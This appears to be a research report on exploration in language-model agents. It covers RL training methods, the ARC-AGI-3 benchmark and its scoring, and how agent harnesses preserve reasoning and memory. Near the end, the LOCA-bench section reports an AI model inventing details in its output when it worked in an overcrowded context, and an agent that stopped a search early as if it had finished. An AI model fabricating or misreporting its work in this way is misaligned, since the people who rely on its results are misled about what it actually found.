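Several controls support this explanation. Training failed when the coordinates were random, so the extra sentence has to be true. When the model trained on its own uncorrected descriptions, pass@1 on Sokoban reached only 39.2%. Training on records of random moves gave 20.2%, which means the method needs a model that already plays somewhat sensibly.

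The method's reliance on true boards limits where it can be used. A simulator supplies them, but an agent on an unfamiliar website would have to work out the true state. The training also did not generalize to other games. After training on Sokoban, the model solved 15.9% of FrozenLake boards on the first attempt, slightly fewer than the 17.2% it solved without that training.

### Penalising repeats

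In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) change the reward itself. Software records every observation in an episode, and whenever a new observation exactly matches an earlier one, the agent receives a penalty equal to one fortieth of the reward for success. Ten repeats therefore subtract a quarter of that reward. Unlike the classical novelty bonuses, this method counts repeats only within an episode and gives the agent nothing extra for finding something new.

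The penalty can also teach an agent which actions are possible. If the environment gives the same error message for every impossible action, the agent isn't penalized for the first one it tries in an episode. It is penalized for every later one, even if it hasn't tried that action before, because the message repeats.

Dupty and colleagues trained two agents on ALFWorld, one with the penalty and one without, and kept all other settings identical. After 100 training steps, they tested both in rooms that had not appeared in training. The agent trained with the penalty repeated an earlier observation in 36.6% of steps, compared with 61.8% for the other agent. It also found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8%. This is good evidence that the penalty improved exploration and didn't merely suppress repetition.

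The results from WebShop are harder to interpret. With longer training, the agent succeeded in 78.3% of episodes, compared with 65.0% for GiGPO, an extension of GRPO. But the two methods had almost the same rate of repetition, 40.8% and 43.3%, so less repetition can hardly explain the gap. Dupty and colleagues also took GiGPO's success rate from its original publication rather than running GiGPO under their own conditions.

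Exact matching works in ALFWorld because its messages come from fixed templates. On a live web page, a changing clock or advertisement would make every observation look new. In a maze, exact matching could penalize an agent for sensibly walking back out of a dead end, because the agent may see the same squares again.

### Exploration as a task of its own

Ye and colleagues reward exploration directly. In one of every six training attempts, the agent has no task and its reward is its checkpoint coverage. In the other five, it earns the usual reward for completing a task. At test time, the agent can explore first, summarize what it found, and then start the task with that summary in its prompt.

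| Average success rate across three environments, % | Task straight away | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for tasks | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for exploration | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

The model rewarded only for exploration doubled its task success rate. It probably learned which commands work and how the environments behave, which helps with almost any task in them. The model rewarded for both exploration and task completion did better than the one trained on tasks alone, even when it had no chance to explore first. In failed episodes, agents trained this way repeated their actions 24.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for agents trained only on tasks.

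For the model trained on both, exploring first added only 2.3 points and took extra steps. Exploring first may still be worthwhile if an agent has many tasks to do in the same place. The training also requires someone to list what is worth finding, and no such list exists for an unmapped place.

### Notes that make a rare move likely

In ScienceWorld, an agent trained with GRPO was told to turn on a red light bulb, but there was no red bulb in the room. The agent kept trying to focus on one instead of looking elsewhere, and its score stopped improving. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and proposes EMPO², a method that lets the model learn from its failures by describing them in words.

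After each episode, the model writes a short tip about what went wrong, and software stores it. Relevant tips appear in the prompt for some later attempts. Suppose the model searches the next room in one of every 1,000 attempts without a tip and one of every five with a tip. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one search is then 0.8% without tips and 83% with them, so tips give the reward many more chances to reinforce searching.

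Training then uses these attempts in two ways. Sometimes it updates the model with the tips still in the prompt, which teaches the model to use them. At other times it removes the tips and raises the probability that the model takes the successful actions without them. This second kind of update is *off-policy*, because the actions came from a different distribution than the one being trained. EMPO² also adds a novelty bonus.

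ScienceWorld scores run from −100 to 100. On new variants of the training tasks, EMPO² averaged 75.9 even without access to its stored tips, compared with 33.2 for GRPO. On one task, which involves powering an electrical component, the score rose from 15.1 to 94.3. Leaving out either kind of update worsened results on the two tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it.

The method only partly removes the limit on rare moves. Updates on very improbable tokens made training unstable, so the method excludes any token whose probability without the tips is below a threshold. If a move depends on such a token, the model can make it with a tip, but this update won't teach the model to make it without one.

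### Longer reasoning and more kinds of task

A model can also explore within its reasoning by trying one approach to a problem, rejecting it and trying another. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models rarely do this for long because every token brings another chance to stop. If a model had a 0.1% chance of stopping at each token, only about one in 3,000 of its texts would reach 8,000 tokens.

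Their training penalises a wrong answer if the reasoning was shorter than a target length. Correct answers carry no such penalty, so it doesn't encourage the model to pad them. Another penalty applies when the same ten-token string appears too often. Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 49.4% to 53.8%. However, the method measures variety by counting different ten-token strings, so it can count one idea worded in two ways as two ideas. The tests also didn't include an environment that the model could query. Longer reasoning may help less in such environments, as it did with the choice of presses in Guiomar and colleagues' button game.

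In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) instead train a model across many exploration tasks, a method they call PAPRIKA. A model trained on only one game can earn its reward by learning that game's rules, as the failed transfer from Sokoban to FrozenLake suggests. Ways of gathering information are among the few things that remain useful across many different games. Liu and colleagues report some preliminary evidence that a habit of exploring can carry over. When they moved agents trained with EMPO² to a different ScienceWorld task and let them collect new tips, performance improved by 136% on average within ten steps, with no change to the weights.

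### Does the training go beyond the base model?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. They allow that longer training or interaction with an environment might change this. By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues report in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues describe the ProRL training as longer and carefully controlled.

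The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability the base model already has. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts will find no solution 97% of the time. If training raises the rate to one in ten, solving the problem will look like a new ability at pass@256, although the base model could have solved it with more attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts.

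Training can also take a model beyond what its base model can realistically sample. A model that picks the right move half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of completing a five-link chain, so it soon earns a reward there. If what it learns carries over to longer chains, it can then learn to complete ten links, and later twenty. The evidence that learning carries over in this way is modest so far. Chen and colleagues trained a model on small Sokoban boards with one box and tested it on larger boards with two. It solved 0.9% of the larger boards on the first attempt, compared with 0.1% for a model trained directly on them.

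In 2026, Cai and colleagues again tested the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, using five models and three mathematics tests. On average it lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, which fits the view of Yue and colleagues, but some results changed much more, in both directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, pass@256 on a set of 500 problems fell from 73.6% to 55.4%, a loss of about 90 problems. For Qwen3-8B, it rose on all three tests, from 12.2% to 36.7% on one.

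That rise may come from Qwen3-8B learning to work within the test conditions, such as a length limit, rather than learning new mathematics. Before training, it solved only 20.3% of the 500 problems on the first attempt, while Wang and colleagues measured 82.8% for the smaller Qwen3-4B on the same test. The test conditions may therefore have lowered Qwen3-8B's starting score.

Cai and colleagues got a more consistent improvement by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Across all five models, the trained versions solved 226 of the 538 cases that the base models had not, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, so the number of unsolved cases fell by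 188. Some changes in both directions are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail to solve it in about a third of such tests.

The teacher's solutions included steps the model might never have sampled, so these gains don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised success no matter how many attempts the model was allowed.

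Interaction with an environment may widen what a model can do even without a teacher, at least for a time. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on Sokoban, pass@k rose for the first 400 steps, even with 1,024 attempts per board, but fell over the next 600, so the extra training reduced the range of boards the model could solve. Longer training seems to help only when it keeps producing new kinds of success instead of mostly repeating old ones.

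## Can current systems find their way in a world they have never seen?

The models trained on Sokoban and ALFWorld had practised in the same kind of world before the test. An agent that opens an unfamiliar program gets no such practice. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that imitates this situation with 135 small video games that have no instructions and no stated goal. At launch, every leading language model scored below 1%. By late November, five models had scored above 97%, partly because the foundation had changed how it ran the test.

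### A game as the player meets it

In the public game cd82, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with no text. The grid shows a pattern in the top left corner and a container elsewhere. The player knows which actions the game accepts but not what they do. Each game uses only some of the possible actions, which are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The screen doesn't change until the player acts.

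A player can learn in a few presses that one key turns the container and another makes it dip or pour paint. The player must then guess that the pattern in the corner is a target to copy, and that the container's direction decides where the paint goes.

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) divides the work into four abilities. *Exploration* is pressing keys to find out what they do. *Modelling* is turning the observations into rules that predict the next screen. *Goal-setting* is working out that the corner pattern is something to copy. *Planning and execution* is choosing a sequence of turns and dips, and correcting it when the result looks wrong. The score doesn't separate the four, because it counts only the total number of actions a player needs.

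The designers tried to ensure that the only prior knowledge that would help is what people learn very early, such as that objects persist and things fall. The games contain no letters, digits, recognisable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go", and their code names reveal nothing about them. These choices remove the kind of cue that misled models in Austin and colleagues' experiments.

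The designers also tried to rule out winning by luck. Their software maps each level as a graph of states connected by actions and estimates how often random moves would win. They accept a level only if random moves would win at most once in 10,000 tries. First levels serve as tutorials and may be easier. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

Before the launch, simple exploration programs did better on preview games than language models later did on the full benchmark. StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 competition, used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those actions. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The paper describes it and the runner-up as informed search, which tries as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. The preview had far fewer games, so its scores are not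 directly comparable with later ones.

### What "100% for humans" means

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. To establish this, it paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, once each. Only first runs count, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that this is to measure learning rather than memorisation. A game qualified if at least two people finished every level. The designers revised or dropped games that failed this test.

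A typical person does not solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with every level complete. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, as did eight of the eleven who tried cd82, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The private games, which the foundation uses for scoring, are harder for people as well.

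The pseudonymous critic momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking" in *momom2's Shortform*, meaning that the analysis was chosen to get the wanted result. This is a fair criticism of the headline comparison, because the 100% is the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the figure below 1% measures how efficiently a single system played. But selecting solvable games is a reasonable way to build the test, since we would learn very little from a machine's failure at a game that nobody can solve.

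### How the score works

The score is called RHAE, for Relative Human Action Efficiency. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rule at launch, each completed level earned

level score = (h / a)², capped at 1,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. An unfinished level scores zero. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the level scores 25%. If the AI needed 100, it scores 1%. Reasoning between actions is free.

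The foundation squares the ratio so that trying everything until something works earns little. In official tests, it also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and the AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 would be stopped at 50 and score nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A system that cleared only the first level of every game, at human efficiency, would score 6.7% if the games had five levels and 1.8% if they had ten. Scores below 1% at launch therefore mean the models mostly failed the tutorial levels or needed far more actions than people did.

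In April, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median of those who completed the level. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest action count unreachable, so a lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone could not meet. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level no longer keeps an otherwise excellent player below 100%. A separate cap on each game stops a system from using the extra points to make up for unfinished levels.

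Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 actions, and an AI needs 50. The AI scores 25% against the old baseline of 25 actions and 64% against the new baseline of 40. The foundation put the net effect of its changes at half a percentage point. That may have been true in April, when models hardly finished any levels, but the new baseline matters much more for a system that plays about as well as a person. All the high scores since then use the easier baseline.

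momom2 also objects that the rule punishes anything below human performance and hides anything above it, so that it comes close to a yes-or-no test. Below the human level, this is an exaggeration. A system that needs 20% more actions than the baseline scores 69%, and one that needs 50% more scores 44%. The objection is stronger at the top, where a system that needs half as many actions as people do gets the same score as one that needs 15% fewer. Once several systems are near 100%, the score can't show which of them explores best.

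### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded runs on the public games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the hidden games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning under normal test conditions, so ARC Prize ran it in a different mode for this analysis.

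The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. Opus 4.7 did this on two games, cd82 and cn04, and scored zero on both. On cd82, it knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern. On cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape by move 23, but then tried to make whole shapes overlap and followed a sign of progress that had nothing to do with winning.

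The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand and ls20 as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. An analogy can be a good first guess, but testing a wrong one uses up actions. The games' designers had removed words and recognisable symbols, but a slight visual resemblance was still enough to cause these mistakes.

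In other runs, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character, a mistake that did not matter on that level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the early win stayed in Opus's context as apparent evidence for its false theory. It settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. On ar25, Opus correctly identified the mirrored movement by its fourth move and won the first level. On the second level, it took 227 moves to discover that the mirror's axis can move, and then it invented rules about punching holes.

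Opus tended to commit early to a wrong explanation, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but did not act on it. On ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found two similar failures in GPT-4, which either settled too early or never settled.

ARC Prize gives examples of the three failures but doesn't report how often each occurred, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to the low scores. In several of the examples, though, the model saw what it needed within a few moves. On cd82, for example, Opus failed more at modelling than at exploration.

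### From below 1% to 100%

The table tracks scores on the 55 *semi-private* games, which developers don't receive in advance but their models encounter during testing. Scores after launch come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for Astra and from ARC Prize's *Results* for the other models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch | 0.37% |
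| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

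The foundation runs these tests itself. Five AI laboratories sponsor the benchmark, and according to ARC Prize an independent academic panel audits the process.

At launch, the foundation gave models no tools and only a brief prompt to win the game. Its case against special software rests on an experiment with a Duke University harness, whose designers had worked with three public games. On a variant of a different game, tr87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that hand-built strategies don't carry over reliably to new games. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help when ordinary people don't. But the tr87 result also shows that a model that scores zero could still have considerable ability, because the same model did so much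 better with the harness.

In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 with that harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that harnesses made for the benchmark are still not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable.

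That is roughly the difference between the two scores for Astra. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra played the same games with both, so the 37-point gap comes from what it could retain. But the harness can't explain the whole rise since July, because even with the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had.

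The *Results* page does not list the harness used for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 is consistent with use of the Provider Adapter, and the other high scores may come from similar conditions. Reading Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% as an improvement on Astra's 62.7% would therefore be a mistake.

Increasing the reasoning effort helped Astra much more when it had only its notes. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer actions and the software called the model less often. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored above 98% at every effort level from medium up. Extra effort may partly make up for the lost reasoning. Gemini also had to redo its reasoning at every step in the hidden-rule tests of Xu and colleagues.

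Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because it implies a score far above 62.7%. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is harder to beat than a median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize also reports that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state, which is close to what systems do when they write a game's rules as code.

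Action counts leave out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. Participants in the foundation's study received roughly $15 for each game they played and another $5 for each one they solved, and a successful attempt typically took eight minutes.

Many other current models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81% on it, compared with 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmarks in the series, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few finished examples. Meta's Muse Spark Open, also from October, scores 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3 and 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1. A model can therefore be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given but bad at acting to produce the examples it needs. Some of the gap may again come from the harness.

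### What a near-perfect score measures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning there is almost no room left for a higher score. Astra's result shows that a language model can explore an unfamiliar environment as efficiently as people do. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are specific to those models and the conditions under which they were tested.

The foundation considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten only if a system matches human efficiency across all 110 private games. The published scores cover 55 of them. The other 55 are for the ARC Prize 2026 competition, in which entrants must publish their code to receive prize money.

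It is also hard to know how new the games were to the models. The foundation considers leaks from the semi-private set a small risk, but a developer could instead generate a huge number of similar games and train a model on those. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

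Astra's two scores are some evidence that it had not memorised solutions. Keeping its earlier reasoning raised the score by 37 points, and a model that already knew how to win each game would have had little use for that reasoning. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. It could teach a model to test each key, look for a target and check why a level ended. Those habits would help in a new game of the same kind, but perhaps less on an unfamiliar website.

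The games also make exploration easier. Nothing on the screen changes while the player thinks, there are only a few kinds of action, and the first level introduces the basics. A person can usually finish in under 20 minutes. Longer games test endurance, but they are rarely unfamiliar. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which takes far longer than any ARC-AGI-3 game, although the same model scored only 7.78% on the benchmark. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) notes that a vast amount of text exists about Pokémon. Beating it shows that a system can pursue a goal for a long time with the help of that text. Beating ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can learn a short game without such help, but neither result shows that a system can spend weeks exploring a world that nobody has written about.

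Soon after the launch, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that still trails humans on the test falls short of AGI, but one that matches them may too, because the test covers only one kind of game.

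When the foundation launched the third version, it had already begun work on a fourth and had plans for a fifth. If the fourth uses an unfamiliar format, first-day scores would help distinguish a general ability to explore from practice on grid games, because developers would not yet have been able to train on anything like it.

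## How is a text predictor turned into a system that acts and remembers?

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Language models are *stateless*, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, 2023). The model therefore has no record of earlier moves except what the harness puts in its prompt.

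### One turn of the loop

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, every move takes the agent through the same five steps.

1. *Observe.* The harness converts the screen to text, for example a grid of 64 rows with 64 symbols each.
2. *Reason.* The model writes down what has changed, what that might mean and what to try next.
3. *Choose.* It ends its reply with an action in a fixed format, such as the name of a key or a click with two coordinates.
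4. *Execute.* The harness looks for the action in the reply and sends it to the game. If the reply mentions several actions, the official harness uses the last one.
5. *Record.* The harness adds the reply and the new screen to the context and calls the model again.

Each step can fail. The text may obscure what the screen shows. In a text grid, a cell and the one below it are 64 symbols apart, so the cells of a vertical line are scattered through the text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this isn't the main limit, because a model that had scored zero on one game did very well in the same format once a harness supplied a strategy.

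The model may also read something correctly and later get it wrong. In *LOCA-bench*, a test of agents on office-style tasks, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) describe a model that found a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

The model may also try an action that doesn't exist. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs. In one of them, it tried to craft an acacia axe, which the game doesn't have. The interpreter returned an error, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

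An action can also fail silently. In ARC-AGI-3, an invalid action leaves the game as it was, and the agent gets the same screen back. From that screen alone, it can't tell whether the key never works, is blocked at this spot, or changed something out of sight. Voyager's software returns more informative messages, such as the number of ingots the agent still needs to craft an iron chestplate. *VISTA* (2026), a harness for unfamiliar games, has the model predict the result before each move and list every visible change afterwards, so a key with no effect shows up as a failed prediction.

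Recording brings a slower problem. The context grows with each turn until the harness has to leave something out.

### Thoughts as actions

Many early language agents went straight from observation to action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, added the reasoning step. At step t, the agent's context is

c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t),

where o stands for observations and a for actions, and its policy gives a probability to each action in a set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. When the model produces something from L, a "thought", the environment doesn't change and no observation comes back. But the thought joins the context, so it affects the prediction of the next action. The model does the same thing in both cases, which is to continue a text. Only the harness treats some continuations as moves.

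Yao and colleagues gave the language model PaLM one or two worked examples, with no further training. On ALFWorld's household chores, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

On questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, the loop changed the kind of mistakes the model made more than the number. The agent could search for a page, look up a phrase or give its answer. It got 27.4% of the questions right, compared with 29.4% for the same model reasoning without searches. In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without searching and none with it. Of the searching agent's failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% from faulty reasoning, which included repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

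*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct's interleaved thoughts explain its success. It finds that performance on ALFWorld depended instead on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that small changes such as synonyms could lower it. If so, the model was mostly adapting a solution it had just read, and its success is weak evidence that it can explore. The criticism applies less to current models, which developers train to reason at length and which can play ARC-AGI-3 without worked examples.

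### Kinds of memory

Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a scheme for describing such agents. Its types of memory come from Soar, an older architecture built on hand-written rules.

| Memory | What it holds | In a maze |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Whatever the agent needs for the current decision | The walls in view, the goal and the present plan |
| Episodic | Records of past experience | The route of an earlier attempt |
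| Semantic | Facts about the world and the agent | "The east corridor is a dead end" |
| Procedural | Ways of acting | The model's weights, the harness's code and any saved routines |

Working memory is a store that the harness keeps between calls to the model, and the context window holds only the part of it included in each prompt. In CoALA, retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning changes working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. An agent can therefore learn without any change to its weights. After a failed attempt, it might store "there is no dishwasher in the kitchen" and read it before trying again.

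Sumers and colleagues noted that researchers had paid little attention to changing or deleting memories. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that CoALA names facts and experiences separately but has no separate rules for how long each should last. A fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, while a single experience should fade unless it turns into a lasting pattern. For an exploring agent, "The door is locked" stops being true once the agent unlocks it, whereas "I tried the door at step 40" stays true but soon stops being useful. If the agent keeps both in one list and never revises it, it may keep avoiding a door that is no longer locked.

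Of the four types of memory, procedural memory has received the least explicit treatment, according to *Procedural Graphs* (2026). Most of it is stored in the model's weights or scattered among prompts, scripts and skill libraries.

### OpenAI's memory experiment

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI. The model had finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone. It had also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended. OpenAI claims progress through only the first stages of Baba Is You, in which the player solves puzzles by rewriting the rules.

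OpenAI's staff examined the recorded games and found that the official harness kept only the moves and brief notes, not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most the last 42 screens. By the hundredth move, it could no longer see the early key presses that showed what each key does, unless later notes mentioned them.

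OpenAI reran the 25 public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and replacing old messages with a summary once the context filled up. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about six times fewer output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game afresh at every turn. If working out a game takes 2,000 tokens and choosing a move takes 200, a model that starts again each turn writes 220,000 tokens over 100 moves, compared with 22,000 for one that keeps its reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

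OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own model and recommends the same two settings to its customers. Its headline result also combines the two changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with that result. ARC Prize compared 167 cases, each a game at one level of reasoning effort, that Astra solved both with and without its reasoning preserved. With the reasoning preserved, Astra needed 49% fewer tokens and less than a third of the time.

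### Notes and skills

A harness can also have the model choose what to write down for later. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), VISTA gives the model two files, a guide to the game that lasts from level to level and a scratchpad that the harness clears when a level ends. In CoALA's terms, the guide is semantic memory. It saves the agent from testing every key again on the second level, but it can also carry errors forward. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 having wrongly inferred that a click teleported the character, and a guide written then would have included that rule. VISTA therefore prompts the agent to keep a model of the game and revise it as evidence comes in.

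Voyager stored programs instead of facts. GPT-4 wrote the programs, and a second copy of GPT-4 judged whether each one worked. The software saved those that did, each with a description. For each new task, it retrieved the five saved programs whose descriptions fitted best. To avoid getting stuck, the agent moved on to another task after four failed rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested the library by moving the agent to a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and giving it four new tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all twelve attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in eleven and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. In the first world, the library had made almost no difference to how quickly the agent made simple tools. A stone tool took 11 rounds with the library and 9 without it.

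So the saved skills mostly helped on harder tasks that could reuse them. The samples are tiny, though, and players have written so much about Minecraft that GPT-4 had learned a lot about the game before its first move. When AutoGPT, a different agent, was given the same library, it succeeded in four of twelve attempts instead of none. Skills that one agent has learned can evidently help another if they are saved as programs.

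### When a longer record means less exploration

An agent could avoid forgetting by keeping everything, and LOCA-bench tests what happens as the amount to keep grows. Its 15 tasks include compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages, and finding products in an online shop. The instructions stay the same while the researchers add more courses, emails or products to the environment, increasing its size from 8,000 tokens to 256,000.

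Success fell steeply for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2 from 72.0% to 21.3%. Part of Claude's drop came from its 200,000-token window, which couldn't hold everything. But window size can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash fell from 64.0% to 17.3%, because its window holds about a million tokens.

These figures exaggerate the effect of a long context, because a larger environment also means more work, and a single mistake fails the whole task. An agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time completes 50 items without error in 61% of attempts, but 400 items in only 2%.

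The number of tool calls is better evidence about exploration. For most models, it rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, although there was still more to read. In one failed run, the agent had to list every product that met certain conditions. It fetched the first page of 100 products, found no match, and stopped as if it had seen the whole catalogue. The shop had more than 200 products, and the agent only had to fetch the next page to continue the search.

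Zeng and colleagues then tried several additions to the harness at 128,000 tokens.

| Success rate, % | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Summary of old context | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Files for storing notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Tools called from a program | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so the small drop for GPT-5.2 with summaries amounts to two runs. Summaries also had less opportunity to help here than in OpenAI's experiment, where they replaced messages that the harness would otherwise have deleted. For GPT-5.2, summaries began only at 200,000 tokens, while its runs without any additions averaged 141,000.

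Calling tools from a program helped all three models. The model writes a loop that fetches every page and returns only the matching products, so the context stays short and a long first page doesn't end the search early. This works when the model knows in advance what to look for; otherwise, it would have to read more of the raw pages.

A more elaborate harness can also lower performance. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Anthropic's own agent framework, its success rate dropped from 34.0% to 26.7%. On some tasks the model started several helper agents without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in an already crowded context, and it invented some of the details.

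### The model or the whole system?

The scores on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games vary enormously with the software around the model.

| Model | Harness | Score, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, July 2026 | 13.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning retained, old context summarised | 38.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 50.2 | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* |
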